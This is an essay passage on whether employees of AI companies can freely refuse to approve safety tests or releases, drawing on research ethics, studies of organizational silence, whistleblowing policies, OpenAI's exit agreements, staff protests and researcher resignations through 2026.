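Suppose 60 of 100 engineers think a shortened safety test is adequate and approve it. The other 40 think it inadequate, but 32 of them also approve it because they fear for their jobs. Only 60 of the 92 approvals, or 65%, are then sincere. A provider that already expected 60% of its engineers to favor the test learns almost nothing from any one approval. If fear had swayed only 4 of the 40, then 60 of 64 approvals, or 94%, would be sincere. Refusals are informative in both cases, because only engineers who think the test inadequate refuse.

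### Does the comparison hold?

Research subjects owe the researcher nothing, unlike employees, who agree to follow instructions when they take a job. A company could not function if it needed fresh consent for every task. Some people would treat research more like employment. For example, an investigator quoted in *The 'empty choice'* argued that African research participants should receive a salary based on local wages.

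But agreeing to take direction in general does not mean agreeing to every later order. Many universities keep a pool of students willing to join studies, and HHS does not count joining the pool as consent to any particular study, because the students do not yet know what it will involve. Similarly, an engineer who joined a company that promised careful testing could not have known that she would later have to approve a release without it. Soldiers accept far more direction than engineers do, yet their superiors may not press them to join a study. The comparison is limited, because being a research subject is not part of a soldier's job, while approving tests may well be part of an engineer's. The objection therefore holds for ordinary tasks, but not for tasks that the engineer could not have foreseen or that conflict with the company's own safety commitments. Even when the company is entitled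 to give an order, obeying it does not show that the engineer thinks it wise.

Many lab employees are also rich and could easily find other work, so they seem very different from prisoners. This weakens the third premise for some of them. A senior researcher with savings and several job offers risks little by refusing, so her approval is good evidence of her opinion. Her security does not help a junior colleague on a sponsored visa, or a data worker who needs the next assignment. HHS's concern about employees also does not depend on their being poor. Dedicated staff may need a different kind of protection, however. *Ethical Considerations for Enrolling "Invested Parties" in Large-Scale Clinical Studies*, which discusses research staff who might join their own studies, considers excessive enthusiasm more likely than pressure. The same could be true of engineers who believe in their company's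 mission, and a promise not to punish refusal would not address their enthusiasm.

A more fundamental difference is that research subjects have the right to refuse because the research would be done to them. An engineer who will not release a model is usually worried about its users or the public, and she has no comparable right to decide what the company does with its product.

I think this objection defeats any claim that an engineer should have a veto because research subjects have one.

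It does not affect the claim about evidence. If a company cites its engineers' approval as a reason to believe that a model is safe, that approval is evidence only to the extent that the engineers were free to withhold it. A research subject who gives in to pressure mostly endangers herself, while an engineer who gives in removes a check that protects others. In this respect the engineer is more like a member of the review board, and Subpart C requires most of that board to be independent of the prison.

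### A company that studies its own staff

In at least one recent case, employees were the source of the data. In April 2026, Meta announced the Model Capability Initiative, software that records mouse movements, keystrokes and occasional screenshots on employees' work computers to train AI models. TechTarget's *Meta's AI training with keystrokes* reported that staff could not opt out. In a memo quoted in Ars Technica's *Meta will train AI agents by tracking employees' mouse, keyboard use* (2026), the company told employees they could improve the models "simply by doing their daily work". The news coincided with a new round of layoffs, according to Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data*. The layoffs gave staff a reason to avoid attracting attention.

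More than 1,500 people nevertheless signed a petition against the program. In *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt*, Toohey (2026) reported that by early June Meta had told staff they could pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time or request an exemption.

The Common Rule probably does not cover this program, because it is a private company's product development, not federally supported research. The revised terms are still weak by the standards of research ethics. Researchers normally leave people out until they agree, whereas Meta includes its employees until they ask to leave. Anyone who asks also reveals to Meta that they object. The protocol for an Australian workplace trial, *A Brief Workplace Training Program to Support Help-Seeking for Mental Ill-Health*, avoids this problem. Managers may send the invitations, but they cannot find out who took part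 unless the employees tell them. Without a similar arrangement, Meta cannot assume that employees who have not requested an exemption are content.

### Which safeguards a company could adopt

A company could fairly easily have someone other than the boss ask for engineers' views. Someone outside the release team could collect engineers' judgments of a safety test and pass on only the totals, so no manager learns who objected. This works less well in a team of four, where the manager can guess who objected. It also fails if everyone involved answers to the same executive, who wants the release to go ahead.

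A company can offer penalty-free withdrawal only from certain tasks. It could promise that nobody will lose pay or promotion for declining to approve a test or to have their work recorded, but it cannot keep paying someone who declines everything. The timing of pay also affects how free people feel to withdraw. HHS recommends paying research subjects in installments, because a single payment at the end could discourage them from withdrawing. Vesting shares monthly follows the same principle. If no shares vest until an employee has worked for a full year, someone who wants to leave in the eleventh month has a strong reason to stay quiet until the year is up.

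An independent adviser could attend the meeting where managers ask for approval, as the military ombudsperson does, and talk to employees privately afterwards. A review board appoints the ombudsperson, who can check what presenters say against an approved script. To match this, a company would have to write down in advance what managers may say and let someone other than those managers choose the adviser. This confidential advice differs from anonymous reporting, which protects people by hiding who they are.

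A company could adapt the condition that outside volunteers would accept the risks. It could ask qualified people who do not depend on it for income or access whether they would approve a safety test that its own engineers approved. If they reject the test, the engineers may have approved it out of fear, although the outsiders may also know less about the model.

Protections that rely on an outside authority transfer worst to companies. A review board can stop a study, and a parole board can promise a prisoner that refusing will not delay his release. Inside a company, whoever promises not to punish a refusal usually has the power to punish it, so employees need some way to enforce the promise.

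## Why employees with concerns keep quiet

An enforceable promise not to punish refusals would remove one reason employees keep quiet, but they have others. Researchers use the term organizational silence for cases where many people in an organization withhold their concerns. This silence matters for refusal because raising a concern with a manager is usually one of the least risky ways to resist. An engineer who cannot bring herself to question a safety test in a meeting is unlikely to refuse to approve it.

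### How silence spreads

In *Organizational silence*, Morrison and Milliken (2000) wanted to explain why whole workforces, not only timid individuals, keep quiet about problems. Their explanation begins with how managers react to negative feedback. Most people dislike it, and managers tend to see it as less accurate and more threatening when it comes from subordinates than from their own bosses.

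In *Sounds of Silence*, Morrison and Milliken describe three unstated beliefs that managers often hold in organizations where employees keep quiet: that employees are self-interested and untrustworthy, that management knows best, and that agreement is a sign of health. Such managers make decisions among themselves and seldom ask for feedback, except from people likely to agree with them. When an employee objects to a change, they assume she feels threatened by it or has not understood it.

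Employees try to work out together what is safe to say, often from second-hand information. Suppose someone criticizes a plan and later doesn't get a promotion she expected. Her colleagues don't know why, but some decide that her criticism was the reason, and the story spreads. Similarly, a few ignored suggestions can convince people that management ignores them all. These conclusions may be exaggerated or false, but they still keep people quiet. Managers who hear no objections may believe that everyone agrees.

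Morrison and Milliken built this theory from other people's research, and it fits AI companies only in part. They expected shared beliefs to form fastest among people who resemble one another and must coordinate their work, which describes many research teams. They also expected silence to be worse where staff and top managers rarely leave and where the hierarchy has many levels. Those conditions fit the AI industry less well, because its companies compete fiercely for one another's researchers.

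### Fear, resignation and protecting others

Two engineers can stay silent in the same meeting for different reasons. *Associations between burnout, employee silence and voice* (Lainidi, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) describes three motives for silence that earlier researchers had distinguished.

- **Defensive silence** comes from fear. The engineer thinks that objecting would harm her.
- **Acquiescent silence** comes from resignation. She thinks that the company will release the model whatever she says.
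- **Prosocial silence** is meant to protect others. She does not want to embarrass the colleague who designed the test, or to damage the company.

Later work added opportunistic silence, in which people withhold information for their own advantage. The engineer who accepted $400,000 not to discuss a fault would be an example.

A guarantee against dismissal would help an engineer who keeps quiet for fear of being fired, but not one who thinks objecting is pointless. She needs to see that somebody's objection once changed a decision. The guarantee also wouldn't help an engineer who says nothing about a weak test because she fears that a scandal would benefit a rival company she considers more reckless.

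### The fear of becoming a troublemaker

Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, interviewed 40 full-time employees in fields such as finance, consulting and advertising. Of these, 85% had at least once felt unable to tell their bosses about an issue they thought important. Only about half were generally comfortable speaking up.

The interviewers asked why people kept quiet, and many gave several reasons. Thirty percent feared being seen as troublemakers or complainers, and 27.5% feared damaging relationships they relied on. A quarter thought speaking up would achieve nothing, 22.5% feared retaliation such as losing a job or a promotion, and 20% worried about harming somebody else. About a third also mentioned their own inexperience or low rank.

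Milliken and colleagues suggest how being labelled a troublemaker can do an employee lasting damage. Her coworkers stop trusting her and leave her out of discussions. She then struggles to get the cooperation her work requires, so her performance and career suffer. A rule against retaliation would be hard to apply to such a case, because nobody has to decide to punish her and a manager can truthfully say that her work has got worse.

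These figures are rough. The interviewees were 40 volunteers from four part-time MBA classes at one university, and they knew the study was about speaking to superiors. The gap between 30% and 22.5% is only three people, so the ranking of the reasons could easily change in another sample. The 85% counts anyone who had ever kept quiet, so it does not show that employees withhold most of their concerns.

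The interviews support the idea that silence is collective. Of the 34 people who had kept quiet, 26 indicated that colleagues knew about the same issue and were also uncomfortable raising it. Some had become cautious after seeing what happened to others.

### Unspoken rules

People may also keep quiet without weighing the risks each time. Detert and Edmondson (2011), in *Implicit Voice Theories*, studied the beliefs employees take for granted about when speaking up is risky or inappropriate. In interviews at a large corporation, they found people reluctant to offer even suggestions meant to help the company. They then used a survey to test whether the same beliefs existed elsewhere. In two more studies, they developed measures of five such beliefs and found that these helped predict silence even after accounting for other factors.

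One belief is that criticizing a practice insults the boss who is attached to it. Agility Visual reproduces sample wording for the other four. Three are that employees should not raise a problem without solid data or a solution, criticize the boss's area in front of more senior people, or embarrass the boss in front of the group without warning. The last is that companies reward "going along quietly" more than suggesting improvements.

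The rule about data is particularly awkward for safety work. An engineer who objects to skipping a test cannot produce the results the test would have given. If she waits for solid evidence of danger, she may not have it until after the release.

In *Managing Insidious Barriers to Upward Communication in Organizations*, Starbuck (2016) studied 1,032 employees of one firm, using supervisors' reports of who spoke up, and found few of the expected effects of these unspoken rules. Believing in these rules may affect what people remember about themselves more than what they do. But supervisors can report only what they hear, so their reports are weak evidence about the concerns people kept from them.

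A sympathetic manager may not be enough to get employees to speak up. An engineer may trust her manager and still worry about the executive who wants the release. *Speaking Up to Higher-Ups* (Detert and Treviño, 2010) drew on 89 interviews at a large high-tech firm. When employees explained their beliefs about speaking up, they mentioned leaders two to five levels above them nearly as often as their immediate bosses.

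### Psychological safety and the limits of the evidence

Amy Edmondson, who co-wrote the work on unspoken rules, is best known for her research on psychological safety. She defines it as a team's shared belief that its members can safely take interpersonal risks, such as asking a naive question or admitting a mistake. In a 1999 study of 51 teams at a manufacturing company, she found that teams with more psychological safety did more to learn, for example by seeking feedback and discussing errors.

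An earlier study of hers compared drug errors in eight hospital units and found that well-led units reported more of them, apparently because staff there were more willing to admit mistakes. Similarly, an AI company that records very few safety concerns may have few problems, or its staff may be afraid to report them.

Psychological safety differs from job security. A rich researcher can still dread looking foolish in front of people she admires. An engineer on a sponsored visa may be terrified of being fired even if he feels at ease with his team.

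How much employees speak up is only weakly related to how much they withhold. Lainidi and colleagues cite a correlation of −0.15 from a 2021 meta-analysis by Sherf, Parke and Isaakyan, which means that differences in one account for only about 2% of the differences in the other. Someone can argue loudly about research priorities and never mention a doubtful safety test. According to a summary by Psych Safety, the 2021 work, which included a six-month panel study, also found that speaking up depends most on whether people think they can have an effect, while silence depends most on psychological safety.

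A meta-analysis by Lainidi and colleagues covered 84 studies and 34,975 people. Employees who reported keeping quiet more also reported more burnout (a correlation of 0.43), while those who reported speaking up more reported somewhat less (−0.28). These correlations don't establish cause. Keeping quiet may exhaust people, exhausted people may stop bothering to speak up, or a bad manager may cause both. Lainidi and colleagues had planned to examine the direction of the relationship, but they found only one study that followed people over time.

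Most of this research also relies on what employees report about themselves, which is hard to avoid because nobody else can observe a concern that someone never voiced. But a person who is unhappy at work may answer every question negatively, which would make silence, fear and burnout appear more closely connected than they are.

### How losing one person can silence a team

The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed in 1978 how a group's behavior can depend on a single member. In his threshold model, each person has a threshold, which is the number of others who must act before that person will.

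Suppose ten engineers all think a safety test is inadequate, but each will object only once a certain number of others have. That number, the engineer's threshold, is 0 for the first engineer, 1 for the second, and so on up to 9 for the tenth. The first engineer objects, which is enough for the second, and their two objections are enough for the third. This continues until all ten have objected.

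| Change to the team | Who objects |
|---|---|
| No change | All ten |
| The engineer with threshold 0 leaves | None of the remaining nine |
| The engineer with threshold 3 leaves | Three of the remaining nine |
| The engineer with threshold 9 leaves | All of the remaining nine |
| The engineer with threshold 0 stays, but now waits for one other person | None of the ten |

If the first engineer leaves, the other nine all wait for someone else to object first, even though they still think the test is inadequate. In the last row, one person has become slightly more cautious, which raises the average threshold from 4.5 to 4.6. That change reduces the number of objectors from ten to zero, although a survey of attitudes would barely detect it.

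The team's objection depends much less on any one engineer if a second person is willing to object first. If the thresholds are 0, 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 8, any one engineer can leave and all the others will still object.

This arithmetic does not depend on why the first engineer left; she might have retired. But if her colleagues believe, rightly or wrongly, that the company dismissed her for objecting, their own thresholds may also rise. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) argue in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that a disputed dismissal sends a message to the remaining staff precisely because almost nobody can prove that it was retaliation. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026, and they dispute its reasons, according to Koch (2026) in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*. Their dismissal could have the same effect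 whichever side is right.

The model counts every objector equally, although one famous scientist may embolden more people than five new hires. It also assumes that people can see who has objected. If the first engineer takes her concern to her manager in private, the second engineer never learns of it and keeps waiting.

### What insiders at AI companies report

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports insiders at AI companies, has interviewed current and former employees of the leading developers. In 2025 it reported that many did not know, understand or trust their company's internal reporting system. One interviewee felt uncomfortable even asking about the procedures, presumably because the question might suggest they had something to report. Another thought that using an official channel would bring subtle, indirect consequences rather than dismissal. That expectation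 resembles the fear of a damaging label that Milliken and colleagues found in other industries.

These interviews show that such fears exist but not how common they are. AIWI was campaigning for companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, and every insider it had spoken to supported publication. People willing to talk to a campaign are probably more likely than their colleagues to support it.

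A survey could overstate or understate how many employees are afraid to speak up, depending on who answers it. Suppose that 200 of a company's 1,000 employees, or 20%, are afraid. If 10% of the frightened employees answer and only 2% of the others do, 20 of the 36 respondents, or 56%, will report fear. But frightened people may avoid surveys too. If only 1% of them answer, along with 4% of the others, 2 of the 34 respondents, or 6%, will report fear.

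AIWI is trying to address part of this problem with its 2026 survey of insiders. According to AIWI, the survey is open to employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. The questions cover their awareness of concerns, what stops people from speaking up, and which channels they could use. Coventry University helped develop the survey, and the university's ethics board approved it. Respondents do not have to name their employer. To exclude impostors, AIWI recruits through verified routes and includes questions that only insiders should be able to answer.

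These checks can show that respondents work at AI companies, but not that they are typical of their employees. Verifying respondents also conflicts with keeping them anonymous. AIWI promises not to collect metadata, yet says it monitors metadata on how people complete the survey, which might deter the cautious employees it most needs to hear from. AIWI has promised a report, but no results appear to be public as of early December 2026.

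Mousicos (2026), in *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings*, reported a survey by Movchan Agency, a marketing agency, in which 82% of AI workers had kept quiet in a meeting about a safety, capability or accuracy concern because raising it felt professionally risky. Asked why, 42% said they feared the industry would blacklist them, and 40% mentioned losing equity. We can't tell whom the respondents represent without knowing how the agency found them. The 82% figure is also close to the 85% that Milliken and colleagues found among ordinary office workers in 2003, so even if it is right, it would suggest that AI companies are much like other employers. That is less alarming than the headline, but not reassuring, because their staff may be keeping quiet about safety problems.

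Academic work on AI engineers is at an early stage. The University of Manchester's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* describes doctoral research that found engineers recognize ethical risks but workplace culture prevents them from acting. The researchers plan a larger survey to test this.

### Open criticism in 2026

Some AI researchers do speak out. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) described a small group of elite researchers who criticized their employers online and influenced company policy. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and publicly attacked its safety practices, several colleagues who still worked there endorsed his concerns. The departure of an early speaker evidently does not always silence the others, and if he leaves publicly enough, it may push them past their own thresholds for speaking out.

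This is good evidence that fear does not silence everyone at these companies, but much weaker evidence about the typical employee. Curi attributes the researchers' influence to their scarcity, which has driven the largest pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars. These researchers have far less to fear than a junior engineer does, and they are also the people outsiders are most likely to hear. Because voice and silence are only weakly correlated, someone who argues publicly about regulation may still keep quiet in private about a particular test.

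Large open letters are even harder to interpret. In July 2026, employees of several AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace AI development deliberately. The list eventually reached 1,171 signatories. John Schulman wrote that he signed partly because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. In Granovetter's terms, a public list lets each person see how many others have already acted. But Anthropic's chief executive also signed, and both Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed the letter, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (2026). An employee of either company who signed was agreeing with her employer, so her signature is little evidence of whether she would dare to disagree.

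### Permission that nobody uses

Companies have begun to explain how employees may raise concerns. OpenAI published a whistleblowing policy in 2024, and The Information later reported that OpenAI had updated it after Anthropic took similar steps. Clear rules should help employees who did not know a channel existed, but they help less with those who know about it and expect nothing good to come of using it.

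Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, from December 2025, said that most OpenAI staff could lose their jobs at short notice, along with large future payouts, and that OpenAI's reporting channels ran through its legal team, which would also have to defend the company. The journalist who wrote it has worked with many whistleblowers and said that almost all of them had tried an official channel before going to the press. That is encouraging, but the journalist's experience doesn't cover people who never told anyone about their concerns.

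Suppose a company announces that any engineer may decline to approve a safety test without penalty, and a year later nobody has done so. The tests may all have been good, or engineers may have thought that declining would change nothing, feared that colleagues would see them as difficult, or each waited for somebody else to go first. Managers who know only that nobody declined cannot tell which explanation is right. Morrison and Milliken warn that once people distrust a system, they may remain cynical even when management sincerely starts asking for criticism.

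A manager may feel reassured when many people could have objected and nobody did, but how reassured she should be depends on whether they decided independently. Suppose she thinks a test is equally likely to be adequate or inadequate. If it is adequate, none of the ten engineers will object. If it is inadequate, all ten will notice, and each has a 50% chance of mentioning it, whatever the others do. The chance that all ten stay silent about an inadequate test is then 1 in 1,024, so if she hears nothing, she can be about 99.9% sure that the test is adequate.

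Now suppose that nine of the engineers wait for the tenth, who has the same 50% chance of speaking. If the test is inadequate, all ten will stay silent half the time. When the manager hears nothing, there is still a one-in-three chance that the test is inadequate. Ten engineers are silent in both cases, but in the second she learns no more from their silence than she would from one engineer's.

Someone outside the team could help here too by collecting all ten judgments at once and passing on only the totals, so that nobody would have to go first. This would help less with engineers who expect the company to release the model regardless, because they may not bother to answer honestly, or at all.

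## How much power lab employees have to refuse

Employees' power to refuse depends partly on how much their employer needs them, which they may underestimate. In November 2023, OpenAI's staff threatened to leave together, which could have seriously damaged the company, and got their dismissed chief executive back within days. In April 2024, Google dismissed about 50 people over a protest and kept the contract they had protested against. Those employees could not have done Google serious damage.

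### What binds staff and what frees them

Researchers who leave lose their unvested equity. While the company is private, they also usually need its permission to sell vested shares, so a former employee can be a millionaire on paper and still depend on the company's goodwill.

*Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public. Once staff can sell their shares freely, the companies will have less power over those who leave. Until then, the prospect of a listing increases that power, because anyone who resigns gives up unvested shares shortly before they become easy to sell.

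Contracts also restrict what people may say. A confidentiality agreement prohibits staff from revealing company information. A non-disparagement agreement prohibits them from criticizing the company, even if everything they say is already public.

An engineer on an H-1B visa, a common US work visa, generally has 60 days after losing his job to find another sponsor, change his immigration status or leave the country. A famous researcher could probably find a sponsor in a week, but others might need longer than 60 days. Few companies train the largest models, and many of their senior staff have worked together, so an engineer who gets a reputation for being difficult at one company may also struggle to join another.

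Scarcity gives AI researchers bargaining power. Curi reports that the most sought-after get enormous pay, favorable vesting schedules and wide freedom to comment on the industry online. An OpenAI investor told her that chief executives must prioritize safety and embrace regulation to keep such people. If that is true, these researchers can influence a company without making threats, because its executives already know what would make the researchers leave.

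Wealth makes employees freer to refuse their employer only if the employer can't take it away. Suppose, with invented figures, that a senior researcher has $5 million in savings and would forfeit $2 million by resigning, while a junior engineer has $50,000 in savings and would forfeit $400,000. The researcher would lose five times as much as the engineer but could still live comfortably, while the engineer's savings would cover rent for some months.

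A few people protect their freedom to speak and to leave before they join. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, left the funder Open Philanthropy to help Anthropic design the character of its model Claude. His post *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* describes his terms. Anthropic must approve what he publishes about his work there, but he can write freely about everything else, including AI, if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. He also planned to arrange his finances so that he would be comfortable if he left or if Anthropic's shares lost value. He expected that social pressure might still affect what he wrote. Candidates whom a company badly wants to hire are best placed to ask for terms like these.

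### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign an agreement never to criticize the company. The journalist Kelsey Piper revealed the terms in Vox. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes her as writing that even acknowledging the agreement existed would violate it. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity. In a passage Willison quotes, Piper estimated that the equity was likely worth millions of dollars.

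OpenAI could also pressure people without canceling their equity. Staff could normally sell it only in sales that the company organized, and the documents let OpenAI exclude people from those sales. A former employee might therefore have kept equity that she could never sell. Some people had only a week to decide whether to sign, according to Gizmodo.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, resigned from OpenAI in April 2024 because he had lost trust in its leaders to handle advanced AI responsibly. He refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement, which put his equity at risk. Sayidali and colleagues put that equity at nearly $2 million, and Kokotajlo said it was about 85% of his family's net worth. If he thought OpenAI had a 50% chance of canceling it, his expected loss was about $1 million, but that figure understates the sacrifice because the equity was most of what his family had.

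After Vox published its first story, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. Getahun's *Sam Altman addresses 'potential equity cancellation' in OpenAI exit agreements* reports that he also said he had not known about the provision allowing it. Vox then obtained documents containing such provisions. Altman had reportedly signed some of these documents, as had the company's chief strategy officer and its former head of personnel. Altman was responsible for the provision whether or not he had read it.

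Within days, OpenAI told former employees in writing that it had not canceled their vested equity and would not. It also released most of them from their promise not to criticize the company.

OpenAI says no one lost equity for refusing to sign, but this is a weak defense of the clause, because a threat can work without being carried out. The company's statement doesn't show how many people kept quiet because they thought they would lose their equity.

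Kokotajlo had already resigned, so he had no more work to withhold, but his refusal mattered because it became public. OpenAI competes for researchers, who now knew that if they left, it might threaten to take back pay they had already earned. Keeping the clause had come to hurt the company more than dropping it would. His sacrifice also made him hard to dismiss as someone trying to profit from a complaint. But OpenAI gave way only after the press coverage. Vox's reporting, the leaked documents and the departure of two prominent colleagues that same week all added to the pressure, so we can't say what his refusal would have achieved alone.

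In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They complained that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help because many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. They asked AI companies to

- stop using agreements that prohibit criticism about risks;
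- give staff an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and independent experts;
- support a culture of open criticism;
- promise not to retaliate against people who go public after other channels have failed.

Five of the 13 still worked for one of the two companies. Four, all at OpenAI, signed anonymously, and the fifth, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, gave his name. OpenAI had already withdrawn its threat to cancel equity, so the four apparently feared something else, such as losing their jobs.

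### What other companies' agreements say

In July 2024, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that his company had never tied non-disparagement agreements to vested equity. But it had included them by default in severance agreements and in some contracts outside the United States. McCandlish said Anthropic was removing these terms and would not enforce the old ones against anyone who wanted to raise safety concerns.

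Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind's contracts with some of its British staff kept them from joining a competitor for up to a year, while still being paid. Such a clause lets people speak but weakens their threat to join a rival, which gives researchers much of their power. California, where most of the leading AI companies are based, does not enforce such clauses.

Waiting periods for equity differ too. New staff at Anthropic receive no equity until they have worked there for six months, a former employee told Axios. OpenAI dropped its six-month wait in December 2025, according to The Wall Street Journal, so that new staff could take risks without fearing dismissal before their first shares vested. The change should also make it easier for them to object. Companies rarely publish their full contracts, so outsiders know the terms mainly from company statements and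 leaks.

### The threat to join Microsoft

OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on November 17, 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to join a new Microsoft subsidiary unless the board reinstated him and resigned. Altman was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

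Microsoft had promised jobs to everyone at OpenAI, so employees would have lost little by leaving. In Clark and colleagues' model, an outside option like this gives a protest its force. The size of the group also protected them, because the board could hardly punish the next person to sign after 600 others had.

Staff also had money at stake. Investors were about to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt. The board could see that many employees would be better off if it met their demands. In Schelling's terms, the letter's signers were largely reporting incentives they already had.

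The threat to leave may still have been partly a bluff. That December, Business Insider reported that most staff had no real interest in working for Microsoft and that some had felt pressure to sign. But if only a third of the 700 had left, OpenAI would have lost about 233 people, or 30% of its staff, and even a modest chance of that would have alarmed the board. The pressure to sign matters more for judging whether individual signatures were voluntary, because anyone who hadn't signed was conspicuous once nine in ten colleagues had.

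These employees were defending their chief executive and the value of their own shares. Refusing to release a profitable model would mean opposing the chief executive and putting that value at risk. The episode therefore shows how much power staff have when their interests coincide, but it is little evidence of how many would join a refusal that cost them money.

### Project Maven and Project Nimbus

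Google's staff have opposed government contracts with very different results.

| | Project Maven, 2018 | Project Nimbus, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | AI to analyze drone footage for the US Defense Department, reportedly worth $9 million to $15 million at first | Cloud services for the Israeli government, worth $1.2 billion and shared with Amazon |
| Protest | About 4,000 signatures and about a dozen resignations | Sit-ins at two offices, with nine arrests |
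| Google's response | Let the contract expire and pledged not to develop AI for weapons | Dismissed about 50 people, by the organizers' count, and kept the contract |

The protest against Maven was much larger, and giving in cost Google much less, at least at first. The job market had also changed. Google cut about 12,000 jobs in 2023, and after that its employees had less reason to think it would make large concessions to keep them.

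The Nimbus protesters also took a greater risk by occupying an executive's office, which gave Google grounds to dismiss them for disrupting work, whatever it thought of their views. The organizers said that some of those dismissed had not taken part in the sit-ins. If so, the dismissals also gave other employees reason to avoid the protesters. The two cases differ in so many ways that nobody can say which difference decided the outcome.

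Even the success of 2018 was limited, and employees who win a policy may have to defend it again when the company needs them less. Other contractors took over the work on Maven, and in February 2025 Google removed the pledge about weapons from its AI principles. A year later, staff at Google and OpenAI were petitioning against the use of their companies' AI for mass surveillance and for weapons that kill without human oversight (Lee, 2026).

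### Influence in 2026

Two years after the Nimbus dismissals, elite researchers appeared much more successful than the dismissed workers. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticized. OpenAI also backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, a California bill requiring independent audits.

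These events are well documented, but there is less evidence about what caused them. Researchers and other employees told Curi that they had helped push OpenAI from resisting regulation toward working with lawmakers. A company spokesperson attributed the change to what OpenAI was seeing in its technology, including how quickly its capabilities were advancing. People close to the companies said executives had come to see some regulation as inevitable and wanted to shape it.

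The evidence that researchers influenced OpenAI is strongest for the donation, because they had criticized that particular group and it then did not receive the money. The evidence is weaker for the bills, which OpenAI had several reasons to support. Some of the best evidence comes from a critic, a source close to the Trump administration who complained that researchers had "neutered" the company. He had little reason to flatter the researchers, although he may have exaggerated to embarrass OpenAI's executives. Their influence also had limits, since the company dismissed three safety employees at the start of October.

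The July petition, *Pacing the Frontier*, was an even less clear case of staff power. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, by the three dismissed employees (Korbak, Wang and Balesni), puts the number of OpenAI signatories at 394. But Altman said the company had helped shape the petition's wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The signatories accepted that no company was in a position to slow down alone, and they did not threaten to stop work.

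In a September statement on the New York State Assembly website (2026), a group of state lawmakers urged AI companies to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing" framework immediately. The petition may have helped spread the idea, but the lawmakers were already behind three state AI safety laws and might have made a similar demand without the petition.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon announced on September 8, 2026 that he was leaving Anthropic and the AI industry. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Coxon argued that safety work at both companies was inadequate given the pressure they were under, and that private companies should not make decisions about superintelligence on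 their own.

Coxon left Anthropic two months before any of his equity there would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and said he had nothing left to gain from raising the company's valuation. This made him easier to believe than colleagues who stayed. He still owned equity in OpenAI, but he had attacked OpenAI as well. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science work, publicly agreed with Coxon and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. Many people took Hubinger's post for either a blunder or calculated marketing before a listing that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

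Coxon's complaint was hard for Anthropic to act on. He said he had not seen the company compromise safety, and he told WIRED that it was "far and away the most responsible player" of the two, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Researcher Quits*. He feared that competition would eventually force even a careful company to cut corners. Anthropic could not end that competition by changing a policy, whereas OpenAI could delete the clause Kokotajlo had objected to. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research, had given the company even less to respond to when he resigned that February. He warned in a letter that "the world is in peril" but did not specify why he was leaving, according to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026).

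Coxon's posts had 169 million views within five days (paddo, 2026, *I Agree With Jacob*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, and published a plan to keep building. The resignation clearly drew public attention to the danger, but there is no comparable evidence that it changed what Anthropic was developing.

### Leaving or staying

Coxon and Hubinger largely agreed about the danger, but one left and the other stayed. In October, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, urged other safety-minded staff to leave. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), he argued that safety work inside the companies was not slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicted with the goal of shipping the next model. He also warned against motivated reasoning, writing that for years he had believed what he needed to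 believe to continue the work he loved. Emerson's account of cost reduction describes the same process.

Bengio had an interest in the matter because he founded LawZero, a nonprofit that wants to hire such people. But his offer also makes leaving easier, because researchers who can do safety research elsewhere depend less on their current employer. The governments of Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to LawZero's work.

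Carlsmith conceded that there were real reasons to stay, above all access to information and resources that the public lacks. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety* mentions unreleased models and the chance to inform deployment decisions. Carlsmith thought that AI companies were well placed to share credible evidence of danger and to support regulation. He also thought it can be right to work for a company that does more harm than good, if your own work there does good.

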